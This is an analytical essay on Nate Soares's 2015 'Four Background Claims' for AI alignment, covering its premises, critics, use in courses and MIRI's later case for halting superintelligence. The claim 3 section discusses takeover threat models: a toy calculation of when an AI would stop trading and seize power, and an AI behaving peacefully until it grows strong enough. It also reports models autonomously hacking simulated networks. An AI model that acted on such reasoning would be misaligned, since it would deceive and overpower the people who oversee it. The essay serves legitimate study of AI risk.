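# Nate Soares's "Four Background Claims": the 2015 argument for why AI alignment matters

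## What the essay says, why it was written and how it was used

*Four Background Claims* is a short essay by Nate Soares on why the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deserves attention. He published it on 24 July 2015 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. He had been running MIRI for less than two months. The essay sets out four premises: humans have a general kind of intelligence, machines could become far more intelligent than humans, such machines would shape the future, and they would not be beneficial by default. Teachers of AI safety have used the essay as an introductory reading. MIRI has since drawn much stronger conclusions from some of the same premises.

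Two terms come up throughout the debate around the essay. A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Richard Ngo quotes a 2018 definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which says that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By that definition, an aligned system can still make mistakes, and it can serve a bad operator. In the essay, Soares writes about "beneficial" AI, a broader notion, and never uses the word "alignment". But nearly everything he says about beneficial AI concerns the narrower problem of getting a machine to do what its programmers meant.

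### The summer fundraiser

Soares became MIRI's executive director on 1 June 2015. His predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in MIRI's June 2015 newsletter that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. MIRI had only three researchers, with two more about to start, when it opened a six-week fundraiser with five targets in mid-July (MIRI, 2015). The lowest target, $250,000, would let it maintain its current operations and hire one to three more researchers. The highest, $6 million, would pay for several teams taking different approaches to the problem.

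MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser came at a good time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* a year earlier, academic and industry leaders had released an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, was distributing $10 million in grants. MIRI promised its donors a series of blog posts explaining what it did and why, and "Four Background Claims" covered the why. When the drive closed, Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that it had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, which passed the second target of $500,000 but fell well short of the third, $1.5 million.

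So the first readers were people deciding whether to donate. Soares wanted to state the assumptions he made whenever he called MIRI's mission critically important, and he gave each one a few paragraphs. It is fair to ask whether the argument works, but not to hold the essay to the standards of a research paper.

### The four claims and what they support

The claims run as follows:

1. Humans have a very general ability to solve problems and reach goals in many different domains.
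2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
3. If people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future.
4. Highly intelligent AI systems won't be beneficial by default.

For each claim, Soares states it, describes an "alternative view" that a sceptic might hold, answers that view in a "short response", says why the claim matters and recommends something to read. He gives three alternative views for the claim that AI could far exceed humans and one for each of the others. The only opponent he names is the economist Robin Hanson, whom he credits with versions of the view that human intelligence is a collection of special-purpose modules with nothing general behind them. Soares says he is least sure whether an AI system could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over humanity, though he still expects the answer to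 be a clear yes.

The claims build on one another. If humans have general intelligence, then at least one physical system has it, and engineers could in principle build another. If human intelligence is not the upper limit, that system could be far more intelligent than people. Its intelligence would then give it great power over the future, and nothing guarantees that its aims would be good. It follows that if somebody builds machines far more intelligent than people, the consequences will be very large, and they will not be good unless somebody also does work that is not part of ordinary progress in AI.

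Soares draws a modest conclusion from this. He writes that the claims are "the core of the argument that artificial intelligence is important", and points out that billions of dollars and thousands of person-years are going into making AI more capable, while comparatively little effort goes into making it safe. He gives no probability of catastrophe and does not ask anybody to stop building AI.

Near the end, Soares writes that superintelligent systems will have either an extremely positive or an extremely negative impact on humanity. The four claims don't imply this. A machine that is not beneficial by default might be disastrous, but its impact might also be mediocre, or good for some people and bad for others. To rule out these intermediate outcomes, Soares would need a further premise about how much goes wrong when a machine's goals are slightly off.

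### What the chain takes for granted

Soares's defense of the last claim also relies on an assumption that isn't among the four claims, that highly intelligent AI systems will pursue goals. He describes a machine that predicts the outcomes of various actions and then takes the actions that lead to the outcomes it ranks highest. Very capable systems could conceivably work differently, and Soares doesn't argue that people won't build those instead.

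Timing is not one of the premises either, although Soares says in passing that human-equivalent machine intelligence is "likely within a century" and that superintelligence will arrive possibly within a few decades and almost surely within a century or two. A donor who took the later dates seriously could accept all four claims and still give to something more urgent.

Another question is whether anyone can do useful work in advance. Even if a problem is enormous, people living decades before it arrives may have no way to work on it. Soares was aware of this question. He introduced the essay as the first of a pair and published the second, *MIRI's Approach*, three days later.

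That post is mostly about what work can usefully be done in advance. MIRI picked its research problems by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end. Computing power alone would not solve the diamond problem, because nobody knew how to write a program that builds a model of the world, finds the carbon atoms in it, and keeps track of them when the model's physics changes. Soares thought researchers could fill gaps of this kind long before the machines existed. Claude Shannon, for example, described how a computer could play perfect chess in 1950, forty-six years before a practical program beat the world champion.

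Soares declined to make strong claims about timing. Another post in the series, "When AI Accelerates AI", argued for starting early because, as MIRI later summarised it, AI progress might speed up or prove hard to predict. He addressed goals only in a footnote, where he argued that a system that does nothing like modelling the world, predicting outcomes and ranking them "will have a hard time steering the future". This argument deserved more than a footnote, since much of the later debate depends on it.

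Of the four claims, the one that useful work can be done in advance has held up least well. In the comments under the post, jacob_cannell doubted that research should begin by solving problems with unlimited computing power, and proposed testing safety on weaker systems long before superintelligence. Soares replied by imagining that someone asked a programmer from the future how an AI builds its picture of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, and thought it less likely that the programmer would say it was just a big neural network somebody had trained for a long time. Today's leading systems are of this second kind, and their opacity has since become a central part of MIRI's argument.

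### Five theses before, four propositions after

Soares was not the first at MIRI to attempt such a list. He pointed readers to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had written in 2013. Yudkowsky's theses are these:

- Intelligence explosion: a sufficiently smart AI can quickly reinvest its gains in becoming smarter, and will reach very high levels of intelligence before the quick gains run out.
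- Orthogonality: almost any set of preferences can go together with great intelligence, so a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips is possible.
- Convergent instrumental goals: most final goals give an agent reasons to want the same things along the way, such as matter and energy.
- Complexity of value: even an idealised account of what humans want contains a great deal of information, and a machine is unlikely to hit on it by accident.
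- Fragility of value: a goal system that is 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, much as dialling nine digits out of ten does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted.

Yudkowsky derived two lemmas from these. The first is that programmers should have a self-improving machine work out what people would want if they knew and understood more, rather than give it a list of nice-sounding goals. The second is that such a machine takes a lot of extra work to build. He advised starting early and making sure that a careful project had some advantage over less careful competitors.

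Soares includes among his premises that general intelligence exists and that machines could surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky argued for neither, beginning instead with machines already smart enough to improve themselves. Soares's more basic starting point suits readers new to the subject. He no longer treats the intelligence explosion as a separate thesis, remarking only that an AI system might improve its own software. He uses orthogonality and convergent instrumental goals to defend his last claim, without naming either, and leaves out the complexity and fragility of value.

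Dropping them made the essay easier to accept, because a reader can grant that a machine won't adopt human values unprompted without believing anything about how those values are structured. But the fragility of human values is the kind of premise that would have supported the sentence about extremely good or extremely bad outcomes, which is unsupported without it.

In a 2017 talk at Google, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares gave "four key propositions" that differ from the essay's four claims. The first is that goals and capabilities are orthogonal. The second is that most objectives, pursued hard enough, favour strategies, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, that bring the system into conflict with people. The third is that general-purpose AI is likely to show large and rapid gains in capability, and the fourth is that aligning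 advanced AI looks difficult.

The 2017 version is closer to Yudkowsky's list than to the 2015 essay. Like Yudkowsky's, it omits the premise that general intelligence exists and includes one about rapid gains. The largest change is in the final proposition. In 2015 Soares claimed that good outcomes need technical work beyond making AI more capable, which could be true even if that work were easy. In 2017 he claimed that the work is hard. He compared it to rockets, which fail more often than aeroplanes because they operate under greater stress; to space probes, which engineers cannot easily repair after launch; and to computer security, where small flaws matter because somebody is searching for them. His main reason was that he had tried to solve the problems and found them difficult.

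### Use in teaching

The essay stayed in use after its fundraiser largely because it is short and comes in numbered parts. Ngo made it the first core reading in week 1 of the early 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals course ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). The previous cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Ngo still put the essay first in a later version, which he retired before the 2023 course. He allotted fifteen minutes to it and noted that the next two weeks would go deeper into power over the future and why good outcomes don't come by default.

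The textbook *AI Safety 101* also borrows the essay's structure. Its chapter on AGI, which describes the field as of late 2023, ends its discussion of threats with a paragraph or two on each of the four claims. The chapter keeps much of the support for them but leaves out the alternative views. I think this is a loss to students, because the format of objection and reply was the best thing about the essay.

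At least one course still listed the essay as of February 2026. It was among the seven main resources for *What is AI alignment?*, a unit of BlueDot Impact's AI Alignment course. There is less evidence that other courses use it. The public outline of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lists weekly topics but not readings. After an introduction to machine learning, that course goes straight to scaling, capability trends and forecasts, and none of its weeks is about whether general intelligence exists.

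People also use the claims as a checklist in argument. *A critique of Soares' "4 background claims"*, written in 2024 by a Russian-speaking reader, began with a friend's challenge to show exactly which claim fails. The reader objected, among other things, that humans were just as generally intelligent a thousand years ago, when nobody faced a threat from AI. That is true, but Soares offered human intelligence only as the first step in his argument, not as evidence of danger on its own. The friend's challenge is also flawed, because someone can accept all four claims and still doubt that the machines will pursue goals, or that they will arrive soon.

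### From research to a halt

MIRI's case for why AI alignment matters has changed a great deal since 2015. MIRI published *The Problem* on its website in February 2025, and it appeared on the forum LessWrong that August. Rob Bensinger was the main writer, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed the text. In it, MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, that it is very likely to have the wrong goals, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal.

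Three of the four premises of 2015 are still recognisable in MIRI's current argument. "Four Background Claims" said that machines could far exceed humans, and MIRI now says they probably will, soon after they match human generality. The premise that highly intelligent AI would shape the future is now that it would be able to destroy humanity. The essay also said that such AI would not be beneficial by default, whereas MIRI now strongly expects AI built with anything like current methods to have the wrong goals. MIRI no longer treats the existence of general intelligence as a premise that needs defending, and notes instead that the leading companies are trying to build AI that can do anything a human can.

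MIRI also filled two of the old gaps. It gave goal-directedness its own section, arguing that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing goals. It also addressed timing, saying that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades off. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

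A conclusion that strong needs more support than the one Soares drew in 2015. One LessWrong commenter, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, complained that MIRI had passed over the possibility of several years with roughly human-level systems, which people could study and use for alignment work. The 2015 essay avoids this objection because its argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI advances beyond human level.

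Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025. Although MIRI describes *The Problem* as independent of the book, *The Problem* opens its policy section with almost the same sentence as the book's title. The argument is still conditional, as it was in 2015, but the predicted outcome is now everyone's death.

MIRI's recommendation changed along with the conclusion. In 2015 it asked for money to hire mathematicians, but in 2025 it called for a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence and an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down frontier AI projects. It doubted that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would find a solution in time, and thought the work might take several generations of researchers.

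In June 2015, six weeks before the essay was published, Soares wrote in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum that he could see few paths to a good outcome. One was to build an aligned AI powerful enough to keep dangerous ones from taking off. The other was a very large amount of global coordination. Both looked hard to him, but he judged the first "slightly more promising".

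## Claims 1 and 2: general intelligence and machines that exceed it

In his essay on MIRI's blog, Soares admits that he does not formally define general intelligence in claim 1, and remarks that people who had a formal definition would be better able to program it. His evidence that humans have general intelligence is that they readily master subjects unknown to their ancestors. Being good at calculus, for example, did not help anyone on the savanna have more children, so if the mind were only a set of tools for solving the problems of the savanna, it would be odd that humans can do calculus at all.

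Soares presumes that general intelligence consists of several faculties and their interactions, but his point is that together they make humans far more versatile than chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, so he argues that if some key part of general intelligence evolved since then, there may be a "relatively short list of key insights" that would let engineers build it.

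One can accept that people are versatile and still doubt that their versatility has a compact explanation. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), which Soares recommends as further reading, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár ask whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or whether intelligence is a "swiss army knife" of special-case solutions. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could increase intelligence by adding more of the same tissue. On the other hand, people are superb at ancestral tasks such as navigation and poor at long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if they were using old, specialised abilities for new tasks. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles.

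### Hanson's modules

Robin Hanson, the one opponent Soares names, thinks "intelligence" is just a word for being good at many mental tasks. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he described the brain as full of well-honed modules, most of which contribute to many tasks. He argued that this was enough to explain why some people are smarter than others across the board, even if the modules vary independently. A machine that did well at a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules. Programmers add and improve these slowly, so Hanson expected software to rival human abilities perhaps "in centuries".

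Soares's summary makes the modular view sound stronger than Hanson's version of it. The sceptic Soares describes holds that computers will never become significantly more useful, because there is no generality for them to acquire. Hanson always found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at nearly every mental task. He expected them to get there piece by piece, with the gains spread across the economy, so he doubted that one project could overtake the world.

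Hanson has a better reply to the point about foreign domains than his argument about modules. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture. He argued that modest improvements in watching, imitating, fine movement and speech carried humans over a threshold, after which they could accumulate discoveries from one generation to the next. A human without that inheritance, he thinks, isn't much better than a chimpanzee. On this account, people can master calculus because they learn it from a culture that took thousands of years to produce it.

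Soares doesn't discuss culture in the essay. He could answer that an individual human brain still has to be capable of learning calculus, and that chimpanzees don't learn it however long people teach them. But this would leave open how much of human achievement comes from the brain and how much from knowledge passed down by other people.

### One model, many domains

The strict modular forecast has done badly. A single trained model can now translate, write software, summarise contracts and prove theorems without a separate module built for each. In his debates with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008, Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that scores the two men's predictions, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc with little hesitation.

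The post nonetheless puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky had thought the AI of the time was about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, short of human level, and he guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson expected broad abilities to come from vast amounts of content and computing power. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and developers trained their models on a significant fraction of everything people have written. Training on human writing fits Hanson's account of human beings fairly well, because a language model, like a child, gets much of its ability from what other people have already worked out.

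Machines could acquire generality, as Soares thought, but they got it from training at scale. He wrote that intelligence looked like something people would "comprehend and program into machines", and they have done neither. One could say in his defence that the recipe for a language model is short: a neural network of a certain design, a simple training objective, and a great deal of text and hardware. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky now concede that AI has progressed by "growing" systems and not by a deeper understanding of intelligence.

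They still think there are principles to find, because humans invented nuclear reactors with brains that evolution shaped for chipping handaxes. They may be right, but the AI that arrived was black-box technology, which Salamon and colleagues had associated with the case where intelligence has no simple theory.

### Are humans general at all?

The argument over claim 1 resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised and only feel general, and he offered chess as proof, saying that "we suck" at it. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considered a system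 general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that humans are general in either sense. They argue that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, since a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, and recommend that developers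 build specialists and judge them by how fast they learn new skills.

Most of this is correct, but little of it affects Soares's argument, since he never said that humans could solve every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conflict with him when they say that people have an incredible ability to adapt, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Orbital mechanics and chess are outside that range, yet people do both. The fact that computers play chess better doesn't explain how people can play it at all. The theorem also doesn't rule out broad ability in the actual world. Salamon and colleagues pointed out years earlier that a general learner is possible if many different tasks share regularities that it can exploit.

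In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue that machines already have general intelligence. They define it as breadth across domains and real competence within them, without requiring a humanlike mind or the perfection and mastery of everything that no person has. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two.

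Chen and colleagues' argument assumes that humans have general intelligence, which LeCun denies. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran pointed to the passage where they make this assumption and set the opposite view aside as too disconnected from most AI discourse. That is a strange reason to give, since LeCun and Hassabis had argued about the question in public a few weeks earlier. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes them for sliding from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a more loaded term.

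Another commenter, Tim Maudlin, objected that good answers don't establish intelligence, since an enormous look-up table could give them too. Whatever its merits against Chen and colleagues, the objection doesn't hurt claim 1. Soares uses "intelligence" to mean problem-solving ability, and a table that solved the problems would matter just as much. (Whether he keeps to that meaning later is a question for claim 4.)

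Soares's argument requires very little more generality than being "much more versatile than a chimpanzee". The reference entry *general intelligence* uses nearly those words for the concept, and distinguishes it from both perfect generality and the general factor in IQ tests, which concerns differences between humans. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that human intelligence is not universal and that generality comes in degrees. For example, Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas the algorithms behind AlphaGo could also play chess and Atari games.

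LeCun and Hanson could both accept the claim in this form, but it no longer supports the short list of insights, which was Soares's reason for thinking that engineers could build general intelligence. He needed that reason in 2015, though by 2026 he could point to the models instead.

### Brains, algorithms and the peak

Soares first considers the objection to claim 2 that brains do something no computer can replicate. He replies that brains are physical systems, and that if certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis hold, a computer can in principle reproduce the input-output behavior of any physical system. (The thesis, roughly, is that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation.) If humans have some further feature, such as conscious experience, it is irrelevant unless problem-solving depends on it.

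The reply works, but only in principle, because the thesis doesn't cover how much time or memory the computer would need. For practical purposes, the list of hard problems that computers have solved is now the better answer.

The third view, that humans are already near the physical peak, is the weakest. Soares says it would be as surprising as finding that aeroplanes couldn't fly faster than birds. LeCun's remarks about chess support Soares, because if even Carlsen, the best human player in history, is poor by any objective measure, there is a good deal of room above the human level, at least in chess. Someone who uses Carlsen to show that humans are narrow can't consistently suppose that they are also close to the limit.

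The second view is that the algorithms behind general intelligence are so complex that people won't be able to program them for many centuries. Soares replies that the genus *Homo* split from other genera only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection. He concludes that whatever sets humans apart from less intelligent species can't be extremely complicated, and that most of the building blocks must already have been present in apes.

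This is decent evidence about the step from ape to human, but it provides almost no information about how to build an ape's intelligence. A programmer can sometimes transform a large program by changing a few lines, but only if somebody has already written the rest, and evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on the rest. Soares sees this gap. He argues that the intelligence of dolphins suggests the building blocks go back to a mouse-sized ancestor shared with humans, and that a mouse shouldn't take many centuries to replicate "given rapid advances in the field of AI". That last step relies on the progress of AI rather than on evolution. Hanson doubted in 2019 that engineers could yet match even an insect at all the small, messy problems it solves.

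### What evolution can't tell its own products

A deeper difficulty applies to the ape as well. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one life-bearing planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Anyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve will still live on a planet where it appeared. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, we can't infer from human existence alone that humans were easy to evolve.

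How serious this problem is depends on an unsettled question in probability. The Self-Indication Assumption holds that your own existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers like you. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more such observers, so the assumption favours that hypothesis by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup> before any fossil evidence is considered. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable. The main rival, the Self-Sampling Assumption, asks you to reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Those observers all come from planets where intelligence evolved, so their existence is no evidence either way, and any evidence has to come from the details of the evolutionary record.

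Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved memory and tool use separately from the human line. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. No selection effect guarantees that we would find cleverness in *other* lineages, so evolving a crow's intelligence from a simple nervous system is probably not extraordinarily hard.

Earth's timing also limits how many "hard" steps there could have been. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Earth has used about 4.5 billion of perhaps 5.6 billion habitable years, so if there were seven hard steps, only (4.5/5.6)<sup>7</sup>, or roughly a fifth, of the planets that complete them would have done so this early. With many more steps,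 Earth's timing would be very unusual. Since the steps on successful planets tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, two of them are very unlikely to fall within the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one did.

This supports Soares, but less than it first appears to, because the model leaves room for one hard step and doesn't show how hard that step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow Hanson's example of burglars who have an hour to pick five locks, where we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock takes a million years on average, the successful burglars will report that it took them 15 minutes or so. The 2.8 million years in Soares's argument could understate the difficulty in the same way. Shulman's slides on the same subject, hosted by MIRI, list a hard step between chimpanzee-level and human intelligence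 as one of the remaining possibilities.

One way to build general intelligence without a theory of it would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they thought another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap without enormous gains in efficiency. Developers instead trained neural networks on text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved. Neither Shulman and Bostrom nor Soares discussed this approach.

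### A thousand times faster

Soares's most concrete argument that machines could exceed human intelligence is based on speed. He thinks physics would allow a simulation of a human brain to run thousands of times faster than the brain itself. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do about 19 years of thinking in a week.

Some people object that the pace of science depends mostly on how long experiments take. Soares finds it hard to believe that a team running 1,000 times faster would fail to outperform the same team at normal speed, especially as it could soon invent better tools. He is surely right, but the team's advantage could be far smaller than 1,000-fold. Suppose 90% of a research project is thinking and 10% is waiting that nobody can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. If the thinking goes 1,000 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/1,000 of its original time, so it finishes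 about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only raise that to 10. A week containing 19 years of thought would yield about ten weeks of progress at the normal rate.

Soares also says that many experiments can themselves be sped up. If the unavoidable waiting falls to 1%, the total speed-up rises to about 91. To reach 500, the team would have to cut the waiting to about 0.1%. Better tools might do this in some sciences, and a fast thinker could also choose its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. The gains will differ by field, and Soares gives no reason to expect the full factor of 1,000 in any field that has to wait for physical processes.

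He adds that, besides reasoning faster than humans, machines should be able to reason better by using the same computing resources more effectively. This was a reasonable guess in 2015, though his only argument for it is that humans are unlikely to be perfectly designed.

### "Likely within a century"

Mathematics involves almost no waiting, and models already do well at it. By Johnson's account, they had reached the expert tier, which includes gold-medal olympiad performance, by February 2026.

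Physical skill lags behind. The Decoder reports that LeCun, in the podcast that started the quarrel with Hassabis, said robots still can't do what any cat can. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "strange intelligence" for AI that is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. They think it is a mistake to place AI on a single linear scale.

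"Much more intelligent than humans" is therefore already true of machines in some domains and false in others. Soares meant something broader, and he thought human-equivalent machines were "likely within a century", barring catastrophe. In 2019, Hanson estimated that it would take at least a century, perhaps several. Less than seven years later, Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models are generally intelligent if individual people are. If they are right, Hanson's dates were far too late. But he had also suggested tracking the automation of jobs as a rough measure of progress, and olympiad medals don't show how many jobs a machine could do.

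People in the field disagree about the dates as sharply as Soares and Hanson did. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Even if Legg is right, a minimal AGI would fall short of claim 2, which is about machines *much* more intelligent than humans. Minimal AGIs might help to build such machines by speeding up AI research. But AI researchers have to wait too, for training runs to finish, and if that waiting makes up a tenth of their work, faster thinking alone can't make them more than ten times as productive.

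## Claim 3: whether highly intelligent AI would shape the future

Soares's third claim is that the decisions of highly intelligent AI systems will shape the future. He bases this on how humans have used their intelligence to fill their surroundings with refrigerators, cars and cities. He expects anything more intelligent to have even more ability to change its surroundings.

Read this way, the claim is weak, and plenty of people who don't share MIRI's worries could accept it. But when Soares defends it on MIRI's blog, he shifts to a much stronger claim, that an AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning a lead in technology or strategy large enough to prevail over everyone else. He is least sure of this claim, but his answer is still "a clear 'yes'". He then returns to the weak claim and concludes that superintelligent machines will probably determine much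 of the future.

The weak claim is enough to support Soares's advice to prioritize research into whatever has great leverage over the future. MIRI's later prediction that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone depends on something much closer to the strong claim.

### Trade or take

Soares considers the objection that the world is too competitive for a machine to beat humanity as a whole, so AI systems would have to work with people and join the economy. He agrees that they would at first, but argues that selfish actors trade only while trade brings them more than taking what they want. A machine built to collect stamps, for example, will probably start by earning money to buy them. With a large enough advantage, it might do better to build nanomachines and turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into stamps.

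Suppose that trade is worth 10 to the machine, a successful seizure of power is worth 100, and a failed one is worth −50. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average, or 150*p* − 50. That is more than 10 when *p* is above 0.4, so the machine trades while its chance of success is below 40% and tries to seize power once the chance is higher.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people could make the machine lose 500 if it failed, it would need an 85% chance of success. If it cared about people enough to subtract 90 from the value of winning, even certain victory would be worth no more than trade. The result also requires seizing power to be worth far more than trading, which isn't true for every goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives her own wish for some good romance as an example. She says control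 of the universe would help with that, but taking over the universe would take so much effort that it isn't worth considering.

Deterrence is probably the weakest of these protections. A critic had pointed out that nation-states often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that states deter one another because their powers are roughly comparable, and that humanity might have no way to deter vastly more powerful machines. They also imagine AI systems under hostile conditions, in which people keep replacing them and taking what they produce. In the toy case, such a machine would gain nothing from trade and lose nothing by failing, so any chance of success would justify an attempt.

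An AI that expected to become more powerful would also have good reason to trade peacefully until it did. Years of good behaviour in the economy would therefore be consistent with both Soares's view and his opponent's.

### The reasons for a "clear yes"

The toy case doesn't show that any machine's chance of success could reach 40%. Soares gives several reasons to think it could, but they vary widely in quality.

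Soares says that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals. This is true, although the United States lost in Vietnam, and the winners were usually whole societies with their own armies and industries. History supports the claim that better technology leads to power, but it is not evidence that an AI system would get the better technology. Soares adds that many possible innovations remain undeveloped, which is correct, but human inventors could develop them too.

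His points about coordination and copying are much better. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human experts take years to train, whereas anyone with the computing power can replicate an AI system. Even Grace, who doubts much of the case for AI risk, guesses that AI systems will coordinate better than people. Still, the copies need hardware that somebody owns, and they will act as one party only if they have the same goals.

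Self-improvement would be the most important reason if it were fast. Grace replies that feedback loops run at very different speeds, and that technology has long helped people improve technology without an explosion. Soares gives no argument about how fast self-improvement would be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes the possibility seriously, and warns that automated AI research could weaken human oversight and erode checks on power. But it notes that the new capabilities could also spread to other people, which would help preserve those checks.

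*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sensibly argues that institutions would still constrain an AI that was brilliant at manipulating people. If an action needs several people's authorisation and a physical key, fooling one person isn't enough. This is less reassuring where there is no physical barrier, as with fast financial transfers or cloud computing accounts that anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure.

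Soares also says the machine might gain its advantage "for itself or for its operators". If the operators hold the advantage, some humans have gained power over all the others, and humans rather than the machine may still make the decisions that shape the future.

### One project against the world

Robin Hanson, whose modular view of the mind Soares rejects under claim 1, also objects to the strong claim. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes his objection at length. Hanson attacks a scenario that he says looks like the plot of a super-villain comic book. In it, a small team finds a big innovation in the design of its AI, and within days to months the AI is better than the rest of the world put together at "theft or innovation".

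Hanson argues that everyone else is also innovating, stealing and guarding against theft. Better software makes it easier to write even better software, but this helps the team's rivals too. The team could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the income from selling them. He lists fifteen reasons for doubt, including that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

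The AI industry of 2026 partly supports his view. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

But a short lead is not reassuring when much changes within a few months, as it has in computer security. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

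AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, without human help in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier range, and its designers did not plant a route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

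This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because the owner of the newest model could for a time reliably do something an older model couldn't do at all. It also makes one item on Soares's list, acquiring hardware illegally, much more plausible than it was in 2015.

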